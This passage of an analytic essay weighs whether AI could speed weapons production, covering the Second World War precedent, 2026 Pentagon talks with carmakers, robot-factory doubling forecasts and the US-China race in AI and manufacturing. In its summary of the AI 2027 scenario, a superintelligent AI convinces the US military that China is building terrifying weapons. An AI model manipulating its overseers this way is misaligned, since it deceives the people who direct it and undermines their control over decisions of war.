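The United States began with a great deal of spare capacity. The Depression had cut manufacturing output by a third, and steel mills were making less than half as much as in 1929. Even so, the country made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods between 1936 and 1938. Hacker cites the historian Alan Gropman, who argues that wartime production was "no miracle" because it grew from a depressed base. By Gropman's measure, industrial output had grown about as fast in the early 1920s.

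The Army had also prepared, though on a small budget, by surveying factories and, from 1938, placing "educational orders", small purchases that taught a firm how to make a weapon before anyone needed it in bulk. The gunmaker Winchester estimated that such an order saved it a year when it expanded production of the M1 rifle.

Existing designs saved time too. The B-24 had flown in 1939, before Ford became involved. The B-29, a more advanced bomber, had no such head start. The Army ordered 250 in September 1941, a year before the first flight, and they did not enter combat until June 1944. Mechanics had to rework many of the early ones, as the Air Force may have to do with its early T-7As.

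In 1946, the economist Raymond Goldsmith found that each major country's peak munitions output was roughly proportional to its prewar industrial workforce multiplied by that workforce's productivity. If that still holds, a country with better weapon designs but a smaller industry than its rival would probably produce fewer munitions, unless AI makes its factories more productive as well as its engineers.

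### How far the precedent holds

Hacker concludes that the wartime example is more useful "as an aspiration than as a model". The clearest evidence is that factories now take longer to build. The average shell-loading plant took nine months between 1940 and 1942, while the recent one in Camden, Arkansas, took two years. The Army began contracting for new munitions plants in the summer of 1940 and had a new TNT plant running by the end of 1941. The new TNT plant in Kentucky is due to take 51 months. Some of the wartime speed came from accepting harm that regulators now try to prevent, such as the waste from a TNT plant in Illinois that turned a local creek red.

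Weapons have also changed since the 1940s. Back then, the hardest parts to make, such as engines and navigation equipment, were mostly in aircraft, which could fly again. A guided missile uses up such parts in one shot. Even in the 1940s, some torpedoes took longer to make than the patrol boats that carried them. Lockheed Martin's Australian branch estimates that developing the capacity to make seekers for the GMLRS rocket in Australia could take five to ten years.

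Weapons makers also have fewer workers to draw on. The United States has lost more than 4.8 million manufacturing jobs since 1990, and the defense industry's workforce fell from 3 million in 1985 to 1.1 million in 2021. Many defense jobs now require a security clearance, and a top-secret investigation took 115 days on average at the end of fiscal year 2023.

The historian Arthur Herman is more hopeful. He credits the wartime success more to mass production than to government direction, and his *How We Built the Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) proposes six steps to revive the defense industry, with large contractors and innovative smaller firms working together. Some of Hacker's evidence also supports a little optimism, since the United States now has a permanent arms industry with far more active munitions capacity than in the late 1930s.

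The wartime precedent seems to apply best to simple weapons. A car-parts factory can't make a Patriot seeker, but it could probably make many of the parts for a simple missile like the Barracuda.

### The 2026 talks with carmakers

The Pentagon has started to explore using civilian manufacturers to increase weapons production. In April 2026, Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* described early talks with executives of General Motors, Ford and other companies, which had begun before the Iran war. Officials asked whether the firms could shift quickly to defense work. The idea was to use their staff and factory capacity to make munitions and other supplies, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration taps automakers to boost weapons production in WWII-style push*.

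By late November the talks had narrowed to drone parts and included the parts maker Magna. Betz (2026) reported in *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford to scale US military drone* that the talks were still preliminary and that profit margins were an obstacle. According to Chilton (2026) in *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones*, no one had signed a deal, and neither carmaker would assemble complete drones.

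Making parts is an important role because suppliers have constrained production in most of the missile programs covered so far. In the 1940s, the end of car production freed tens of thousands of subcontractors to make munitions components. Carmakers also made almost 90% of the bombs that American aircraft dropped, though government-owned plants usually supplied the explosives. The bigger difference from today is that the government stopped the carmakers' main business in February 1942. In 2026 they can still sell cars, so the Pentagon has to offer a contract that is worth the disruption.

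### Which old limits AI might loosen

AI could have helped a lot with the design of Willow Run's tooling. Suppose six months (an invented figure) of the roughly 17 between groundbreaking and the first bomber went to tool design on the critical path. If AI had done this work ten times faster, the first bomber would have been finished more than five months earlier, provided toolmakers could cut the dies as fast as the drawings arrived. They might not have kept up, because machine tools were in short supply.

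AI could also make design changes cheaper. A modern computer-controlled machine can cut a new shape as soon as it has a program, which AI can write. For parts that change often, a factory could use such machines instead of dies, though each part would take more machine time. With such machines, Ford could have put more of the Army's changes into the bombers on the line, and fewer bombers would have needed rework elsewhere.

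Faster layout would have saved Sorensen one night. Simulating his plan might have helped more, because a congressional committee later criticized the line for resembling a car assembly line too closely. But aircraft makers had already warned Ford about this, so simulation results might not have changed the plan either.

AI software should be very good at the planners' arithmetic, such as working out how much copper an army's equipment contains, but it would be worse at predicting how much ammunition the army will fire. American planners underestimated the need for artillery shells in North Africa and again in Italy, and the Army had to ration shells after the Normandy landings.

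Instructions from AI could have helped new workers at Willow Run become useful sooner, and perhaps shortened the roughly 18 months between the first bomber and the peak production rate. They would have done little about the long drive from Detroit, and a plant loses much of the benefit of training when workers leave as fast as it can hire them.

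## Forecasts of AI-run factories and robot workforces

Between 1940 and 1944 the United States raised its weapons output mainly by adding workers, buildings and machine tools, which took more than three years. Some forecasters think advanced AI would remove this limit. They argue that if an AI can do any mental work that people can, it can also control robots, and the robots can build factories, machine tools and more robots. Production would no longer depend on the number of workers, so it could keep doubling until energy or materials ran short.

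The forecasts concern AI that does not exist yet, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do people's mental work at a competitive cost, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people at almost all of it.

### Three versions of the forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and widely read forecast of this kind in a 2024 essay. He expected billions of AI scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Once robots could do physical work too, he wrote, the economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He acknowledged that frictions could slow this down but did not estimate by how much.

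Building an arsenal of a million interceptors would take a long time even if output grew by tens of percent a year. Lockheed Martin aims to make 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year by the end of 2030. If output then grew by 30% a year, it would take about 19 years to make a million, or nine if output doubled every year.

The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is faster and more specific. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI convinces the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons. Both countries then create special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay. The zones make some weapons and consumer goods but use most of their capacity to build more. By the end of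 2028 they produce a million robots a month. Such an economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster.

The scenario assumes that factories convert to new products about five times as fast as in the Second World War, because a million superintelligences manage the work. It presents this as a reasonable but very uncertain guess. American munitions output took about 40 months to peak in that war, and a fifth of that is eight months. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, reports that Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a single plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. The scenario therefore leaves time for about one round of conversions.

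Forethought, a research group, divided the process into stages in its 2025 paper *The Industrial Explosion*. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, go through the same stages:

1. AI-directed human labor: people supply the hands, and AI tells them what to do. The 2025 paper suggested that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robot factories: robots build more robots, and the factories that make them, without human workers. The paper put the doubling time at about a year.
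3. Atomically precise manufacturing: machines assemble products atom by atom. Doubling times might fall to weeks or less.

The argument for the last stage is based on biology. *AI 2027* notes that some plants and insects multiply in weeks and bacteria in hours, so physics allows self-copying at those speeds. But bacteria make only more bacteria, and nobody knows how to build a factory that doubles in a week and also makes missile seekers. The earlier stages matter much more for weapons that a country might need in the next decade.

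### People as the robots' stand-ins

AI could direct human workers before anyone builds a useful robot. In *AI 2027*, the AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct people in every detail of factory construction. A worker might look at a half-finished joint, hear the next step, and have the AI check the result through the camera. Beginners could do skilled work sooner, and a factory could start on an unfamiliar design without waiting for an expert to visit.

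A shortage of workers may not be the main limit on robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, most without advanced skills. The upper figure of 120,000 is about an eighth of the workforce of American airframe companies in 1943.

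A tenfold rise in output is harder to believe, because better instructions speed up only the work people do, not the machines or steps such as the setting of propellant. Suppose skilled labor accounts for half the time needed to make a product and machines for the other half. If AI makes the workers five times as productive, the product takes 60% of its old time, and output rises by two thirds. To reach ten times the output, the factory would also need many more machines or far more output from the ones it has.

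### The arithmetic of doubling

If production doubles at a steady pace, the time it takes to grow by a factor F is:

time = doubling time × log₂ F

Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so log₂ F for a thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten.

| Doubling time | Tenfold rise | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (roughly today's economy) | 66 years | 200 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
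| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 10 months |
| 1 week | 3.3 weeks | 10 weeks |

Forecasters who agree that robots will eventually build robots can still disagree by decades about when the effects will arrive. A robot workforce that doubled every year would transform a long rivalry but have fairly little effect on a two-year war, while one that doubled every month would produce enough weapons to overwhelm any existing arsenal.

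### Evidence on the doubling time

*AI 2027* roughly estimates how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. The authors estimate the plant's weight by scaling up the Empire State Building by floor area, which gives just under 600,000 tons. At that weight, the plant would take about five months to produce its own weight in cars. The authors think the true time is even shorter, since a skyscraper probably weighs more per square foot than a factory.

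Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. At 150 pounds per robot, the same method implies that the factory would take about 20 years to make its own weight in robots, much longer than a car plant, because robots are much lighter than cars. Weight is therefore a poor guide. The method also omits the factories that supply a car plant with steel, glass and thousands of parts, and those factories have to double too. If they weigh four times as much as the assembly plant, the car plant's doubling time rises from five months to about two years.

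In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) does account for suppliers. The analysis uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables listing the machines and buildings each one uses. From the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, Binder calculated that physical output would double about once a year if robots did all the work and most of the output went into new capacity. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changed the result, because they are a small part of what such an economy builds.

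A much simpler formula shows where a number like that comes from:

yearly growth = (share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of equipment) − share of equipment that wears out

Suppose that each year equipment can produce its own value in new equipment, and 5% of it wears out. If owners reinvest everything, capacity grows by 95% a year and doubles in a little over a year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 45% a year and doubles in 22 months, or 20 months in Binder's full model. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. Binder argues that people have little reason to build many more factories, because nobody would be free to work in them.

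This is better evidence than the weight of a car plant, but it describes an economy that has already automated everything. Binder expects the transition to be slower, with total output taking several years to double the first time, because the economy would start with few robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce.

Construction time also slows growth. Suppose an economy would double every year if factories could be built instantly. If each factory takes two years to build, the doubling time rises to two years. At that rate, the factories opening today were started when the economy was half its present size, so capacity grows half as fast as it would without the delay. If construction takes nine months, the doubling time is about 17 months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest Chinese factory construction at six to nine months and most Western projects at two years or more.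 Binder finds that doubling takes "well under two years" even with construction delays, which seems achievable at Chinese building speeds but doubtful at American ones.

### Lavelle, Narayanan and Kapoor: why factories might stay scarce

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, accepts that AGI may come soon. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lavelle argues that whatever is scarce is valuable, and that skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step from a battlefield observation to a fielded weapon. If AGI makes thought abundant, Lavelle argues, the scarce inputs become laboratories, test ranges, production lines and the networks that carry data back from combat.

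Each of these supplies something an AI cannot work out for itself. An AI may propose a new material, but a laboratory has to make it and measure it. A test range shows whether the prototype works. Reports from the front show whether it solves the right problem, and without them an AI could design weapons that perform well but don't meet the needs of the war being fought. Early P-51 Mustang fighters, for example, had disappointing range and altitude performance, and engineers fitted a better engine after pilots complained.

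Lavelle wants the Pentagon to invest before AGI arrives, above all in flexible plants that can switch quickly from one design to another. To keep these plants busy, the Pentagon could buy large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons and move money from maintenance to production. This resembles the plan for low-cost cruise missiles, though Lavelle's reason is that any weapon will soon be out of date.

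In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even very capable AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organizations must change how they work before they benefit. They point out that factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. They also expect slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous, which would include rocket motor production.

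The Pentagon's slow adoption of digital twins supports them, since a digital twin is a far smaller change than an AI-run factory.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the explosion but not stop it. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference to the long-run forecast. Binder also thinks AGI would spread faster than a new machine does, since adopting it would be more like hiring a skilled worker, and people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer. These points are reasonable about the economy, but a country's lead in AI may last only a few years, or even months, and a delay that matters little in a forecast to 2050 could use up the whole lead.

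Lavelle also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that many physical tasks are harder for machines than playing games or writing computer code. Binder replies that robots have lacked adequate control. Industrial arms have had more than human strength and precision for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. Remotely operated machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have also performed surgery, which shows that a machine can do skilled work when a competent mind controls it. Binder's reply is persuasive about what robots could eventually do, but it does not establish how soon AI will control them that well.

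### Rules, energy, mines and tools

Governments can waive some rules quickly, which is the purpose of the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. Competition between countries would have the same effect. But many rules in weapons production exist to get information the buyer needs, and the Army went without that information at Mesquite. Waiving an environmental permit can shorten the wait, whereas if the government waives a live firing, its crews may discover a fault in combat.

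Energy looks like a significant constraint on growth. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants need so much equipment. An economy that didn't burn fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year. But the early robot factories would use only a small part of the existing electricity supply, so they could grow quickly for some time before power limited them.

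Binder argues that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. *AI 2027* forecasts that the robots will depend on human-run mines at first and later open new ones, perhaps on the seabed. Both may be right about cost over the long run, but a shortage of even a cheap input, such as the ammonium perchlorate in a rocket motor, can stop production. If demand for a mineral doubles in a year and a new mine takes five years to open, a higher price mostly determines which buyers go without.

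Tooling seems likely to cause the earliest shortages, as it did in the 1940s. For humanoid robots, the scarce part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids even if they used the entire supply. A million robots a month would be 24 times that limit.

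The reducer shortage would probably not last, because reducers can be made without the clean rooms that chips require, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think a sudden surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. They assume that people run the expansion, so a superintelligence might do better. The "robots" in *AI 2027* don't have to be humanoids, and the world already makes about 16 million drones a year, or more than a million a month.

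The start of a robot boom could lengthen weapons makers' lead times before shortening them. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods in the short run. A missile firm that wanted a new machine tool would have to compete with those investors for it.

If the boom continued, though, it could shorten the queues that probably cause most of a missile's lead time. A country with plenty of spare factories, suppliers and test stands could perhaps deliver a Patriot motor in about seven months instead of 30, even without a faster way to make it. This is the strongest part of Binder's argument because it doesn't depend on new technology. A new kind of interceptor would still need Lavelle's laboratories and test ranges.

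### What wartime urgency adds

Both sides can point to wars. Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after a sudden rise in demand:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times |
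| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times |

American fighter production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year without AI, doubling every eight months, which is faster than Binder's robot economy. But the fighter factories could draw workers and aluminum from the rest of the country, and a whole economy has no such outside source. The growth also ended within a few years, and the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build even with government money and wartime urgency.

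American shell output alone took roughly three years to double despite the urgency, which is less encouraging for a country that wants to repeat this today.

### Factories first or weapons first

A country with self-copying factories would also have to decide when to stop copying them. Suppose that each year its factories can either make one unit of weapons or double their own capacity. The table shows the largest arsenal the country could have when a war begins, if it switches from copying factories to making weapons only at the end of a year.

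| War begins after | Weapons from the start | Factories first, then weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 units | 2 units |
| 3 years | 3 units | 4 units |
| 5 years | 5 units | 16 units |
| 8 years | 8 units | 128 units |

Robots that double in number every year add nothing to the arsenal for a war two years away. They more than triple it for a war five years away, but the country makes no new weapons for at least the first three years. If the enemy attacks in the third year, the country has many factories but only its old stockpile of weapons. In *AI 2027*, both countries put most of their new capacity into further growth yet are heavily armed by 2029, which requires doubling times well under a year or a very large starting capacity.

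### Robots in late 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 worldwide, about four times as many as a year earlier, while Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). One Chinese industry alliance put Chinese shipments alone at over 30,000. A second Chinese body put them at more than 40,000, or 97% of the world total, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The groups may define a humanoid differently.

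Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped from July to September, which brought the nine-month total above 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Denain and Rivière estimate the total for all of 2025 at about 16,000.

Sixteen thousand humanoid robots a quarter is about 5,300 a month, so production would have to double seven and a half more times to reach a million a month. Humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025. At that pace it would reach a million a month around the middle of 2030. Counterpoint's 2026 figures suggest a doubling time closer to eight months, which would move the date to late 2031. To reach that rate by the end of 2028, as in *AI 2027*, production would have to double about every three and a half months from now on.

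Shipments are also a poor measure of work done. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids could not do much useful work, and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. By August leading manufacturers were putting humanoids to work on trial factory lines, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The Chinese report that Tao and Zhang describe said the industry had already moved from small trials to routine use at scale, but it cited the shipment figure as evidence. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026).

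Binder calculates that if a $30,000 robot could work around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Factories would then buy every robot they could get. Their orders so far suggest that robots are a long way from paying for themselves that quickly. Robotic arms do most of the robot work in factories today. About 570,000 were sold in 2025, and production has been doubling only every eight years. A sharp rise in sales of AI-controlled arms would probably be a better early sign of an industrial explosion than humanoid shipments.

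The forecasters have revised their dates in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off its programmers than give up AI for coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the summer the project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and its members' forecasts became slightly earlier again. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends such a slowdown. Without one, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in that scenario, about two years later than in *AI 2027*.

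Those dates are for software. If the robot forecast slips by the same proportion, counting from the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025, production would reach a million robots a month between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Denain and Rivière's estimate is similar. They think that if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, or roughly 400,000 to 800,000 a month.

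## The United States and China: a lead in AI against a lead in factories

If robots don't start building arsenals until 2030 or later, a country that leads in AI before then has to make its weapons in ordinary factories. The United States leads China in AI but trails it in most kinds of manufacturing. Published estimates put the best Chinese models only three to eight months behind the best American ones, while high-end American missiles take 25 to 51 months to make.

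A lead in AI produces fielded weapons before the rival catches up only if the lead lasts longer than the time from design to delivery. The American lead is too short by a factor of at least three, even if AI could design a missile in a few hours. The lead and the time to delivery are closer for a simple weapon. Anduril promised to deliver its first ground-launched Barracuda missiles 8 to 13 months after the agreement, though it had already been flying the missile for more than a year.

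A lead that runs out before delivery is not wasted, because the rival still has to build the weapon too. If each country starts work when its AI becomes good enough to design the weapon, then:

leader's head start = AI lead + rival's time to delivery − leader's time to delivery

Suppose the United States leads China in AI by 7 months. If both countries need 36 months to take a weapon from design to delivery, the United States gets it 7 months before China, even though China's AI caught up long before. If China needs only 24 months, China gets it 5 months before the United States. So a country can trail in AI until well after its rival has designed the weapon and still field it first.

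How long a head start lasts depends on production rates. If the rival builds *k* times as many weapons a month, its total catches up in the number of months of head start divided by (*k* − 1), counted from its first delivery. At three times the American rate, China would make up a 7-month head start in three and a half months.

The first deliveries also fall far short of a useful arsenal. In *Arsenal of Procrastination*, a study for the Washington think tank JINSA, Ruhe and Cicurel (2026) estimate that the United States would need 3.5 to 6 years, even with full funding, to build the stocks of four key missiles that its defense strategy requires. They set a rough target by assuming that a war with China would use twice as many missiles as 39 days of fighting Iran, then adding missiles for a second war and a reserve. Even if the target for Patriot interceptors were halved, the United States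 would still be about 1,000 short.

### How far behind is Chinese AI?

The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, which makes them easy to test against American models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached the score of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026); *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI); and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

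| Skill tested | Source and date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability | CAISI, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Cybersecurity | Lee and Barry, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

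The furniture test is probably the closest of these to factory work, and even there the gap is well under a year.

The size of the gap depends on the test and the date. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability on which top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months later its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on a general index, where the leading American model had the top score of 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights, and 29 days later the gap had grown to 93 days only because time had passed.

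These tests don't cover models that nobody outside a laboratory can use, which may be the ones that matter most to a military. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders of computer systems. About five months later, the company's researchers found similar hacking skills in a Chinese model that anyone could download (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The gap between the two countries' laboratories could be longer or shorter than the five months between these announcements, since both countries may have stronger models in private.

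Access to chips may give the United States a more lasting advantage than its models do. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could therefore run roughly seven times as many AI engineers as China. The ratio for weapons work is probably lower, because American data centers also serve customers around the world and Chinese firms can rent chips abroad.

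More AI engineers would produce more and better designs, but factories would have no more time to build them. Even if AI research sped up so much that a six-month lead was worth ten years of progress at today's pace, a missile plant would still have only six months to use that lead.

### What China can build

The table's ship and drone figures come from *No Solvency, No Security*, an American Affairs essay by an executive at Anduril, which sells the kind of weapons the essay recommends. The castings figure is from Jones (2023), *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict*, and the satellite figure is from a CSIS study described in *China Can Now Build 5,000 Satellites a Year as Space Ambitions Grow* (2026). The robot figures are from the International Federation of Robotics, and the machine-tool share is a rough industry estimate.

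| Industry | China's reported position | Why the figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All shipbuilding | 232 times American capacity | Mostly yards for cargo ships |
| Warships | Builds 3.3 for every American one | Ignores size and quality |
| Drones | Could make a billion armed drones a year, against American capacity for 100,000 | Compares China's potential with America's present |
| Industrial robots | Installed about 295,000 in 2024, against 34,000 in the United States | Most work in civilian factories |
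| Machine tools | Makes about a third of the world's | Still imports many of the most precise ones |
| Metal castings | Over five times American output | Most are not for weapons |
| Satellites | Can build more than 5,000 a year | Rockets still have to launch them |

The figure of a billion drones is hard to believe. The world makes about 16 million drones a year, so China would have to make more than sixty times that many, along with the motors, batteries and explosives for them. But even 1% of a billion would be a hundred times the American figure.

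China doesn't publish its missile output. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon counted about 3,500 missiles in the land-based rocket force, roughly 350 more than a year earlier. That increase does not look like wartime production, though it leaves out any missiles that replaced old ones, as well as those of the navy and air force. Jones cited American government estimates that China was acquiring high-end weapons five to six times as fast as the United States, but those estimates are several years old and cover much more than missiles.

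China's arms industry has serious problems of its own. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) reports that China's first Zhou-class submarine sank beside the pier while preparing for sea trials, and that generals and admirals have been widely removed. Investigations have also reached the defense industry, though the Pentagon concluded that China was still making progress (Erickson, 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). China also lacks recent combat experience, since it last fought a major war in 1979. If Lavelle is right that reports from the front will become one of the scarcest inputs to weapon design, the United States has an advantage that China cannot gain through manufacturing.

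Still, the warship ratio alone means the United States can't assume it would win a production race, even with a head start of a few months.

### Rare earths, gallium and antimony

China also controls materials that American factories need, including rare earths, gallium and antimony. It has 88% of the world's supply of rare earths, according to American Affairs. It also makes nearly all of the world's newly produced gallium, which goes into radar chips. Magnets made with the rare earth samarium keep their strength when hot, so they suit the small motors that steer a missile's fins. Infrared detectors and the primers that fire cartridges contain antimony.

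China has tightened its control in stages:

- August 2023: it began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium.
- September 2024: it added antimony.
- December 2024: it banned exports of all three to the United States.
- April 2025: it began to require licenses for seven rare earths, including samarium.
- November 2025: it suspended the December 2024 ban for about a year.

A suspension does little for a missile maker planning three years ahead, because China can end it in a day.

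New sources take a long time to develop. S&P Global, a data company, estimates that an American mine takes about 29 years on average to go from discovery to production. Reopening an old mine is faster. Perpetua Resources applied in 2016 to reopen the mine at Stibnite, Idaho, which supplied antimony for American ammunition in the Second World War. The company received final federal approval in 2025 and expected construction to take about three years. Building a plant to process material from an existing mine can be faster still. MP Materials broke ground on a rare-earth magnet factory in Texas in 2022 and aimed to start commercial production in late 2025.

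Approval at Stibnite took three times as long as construction was expected to, which is unusual among the cases so far. AI might therefore save more time on a mine than on a missile, by preparing environmental studies and answering thousands of public comments. But part of those nine years went to fieldwork, consultation and legal deadlines, which faster writing would not shorten.

Weapons need so little of these materials that stockpiling them may be better than opening a mine. If each of the 8,000 cruise missiles built in a year contained two kilograms of rare-earth magnets (an invented figure), a year's supply would weigh 16 tons, about one large truckload. The Pentagon could store several years' worth for much less than the cost of a mine. It would have to store finished magnets, or at least the right alloy, because raw ore is useless without a refinery. Magnets from a new supplier would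 also need the same slow approval as any other missile part.

### A weapon that is decisive in small numbers

Production limits would matter much less if AI could invent a weapon so powerful that a country needed only a few. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that it might. The paper calls superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" and describes two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without threatening their nuclear weapons, and one with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat those weapons.

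Their examples differ greatly in how much someone would have to build. The last column is a judgment, not theirs.

| Proposed weapon | What it needs | Does it avoid the production limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that destroys a country's infrastructure | Software and access to the target | Mostly |
| Electromagnetic pulse device | A few devices and a way to deliver them | Possibly |
| Advanced drones | Thousands or millions of drones | No |
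| Tracking of submarines or mobile missile launchers | Many new sensors, unless existing data is enough | Only with existing data |
| Missile defense that stops a nuclear reply | Thousands of interceptors | No |

Even a weapon that works in small numbers can need a huge industry to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with the atomic bomb, and note that the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4% of American GDP. The United States built factory towns to produce enough material for its first few bombs. It then had a monopoly for four years, but did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union.

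In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published by Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, Weisiger (2025) is skeptical of such "wonder-weapons" in general, mainly because of nuclear deterrence. Weisiger argues that as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop, no sensible leader would risk trying to disarm a nuclear power.

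Even a very effective attack on China's nuclear forces could leave some warheads intact. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one, independently of the others. On average six warheads survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. At 99.9% per warhead, that chance rises to 55%, which still leaves a 45% chance that at least one survives and puts cities at risk. If only 200 warheads are counted as ready for launch, the chance that none survives is 13% at 99% per warhead.

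Hendrycks and colleagues would dispute Weisiger's premise, because the strategic monopoly they describe depends on AI making submarines and launchers easy to find. A superintelligence might do that, but the leader who ordered the attack would have to trust a system that nobody could have tested against the real target. The T-7A's wing rock is a small example of a problem that modeling can fail to predict.

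Cyberweapons are the weapons most likely to avoid the production limit, because software needs no factory and could be ready within a lead of a few months. Weisiger replies that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but did not disable the country, and that even a very capable AI can't reliably reach computers with no outside connection. Russia did not have a superintelligence, which weakens the first point. Defenders can also use a lead, as they did when access to Mythos Preview was restricted for months and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

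If an AI-directed cyberattack shut down a rival's power grid and railways, the rival would start repairing them. The attacker's options in the meantime would depend on the missiles, ships and drones it already had.

### Better software for weapons already in service

A country could also use its lead to improve those existing weapons. It can copy new software to a thousand launchers in days, and the improvement applies to every missile in the stockpile.

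Ruhe and Cicurel say standard practice is to fire two Patriot interceptors at each target. If better fire-control software cut the average to 1.5 with the same chance of a hit, the American stock of about 780 in November 2026 would cover as many targets as 1,040 interceptors do now.

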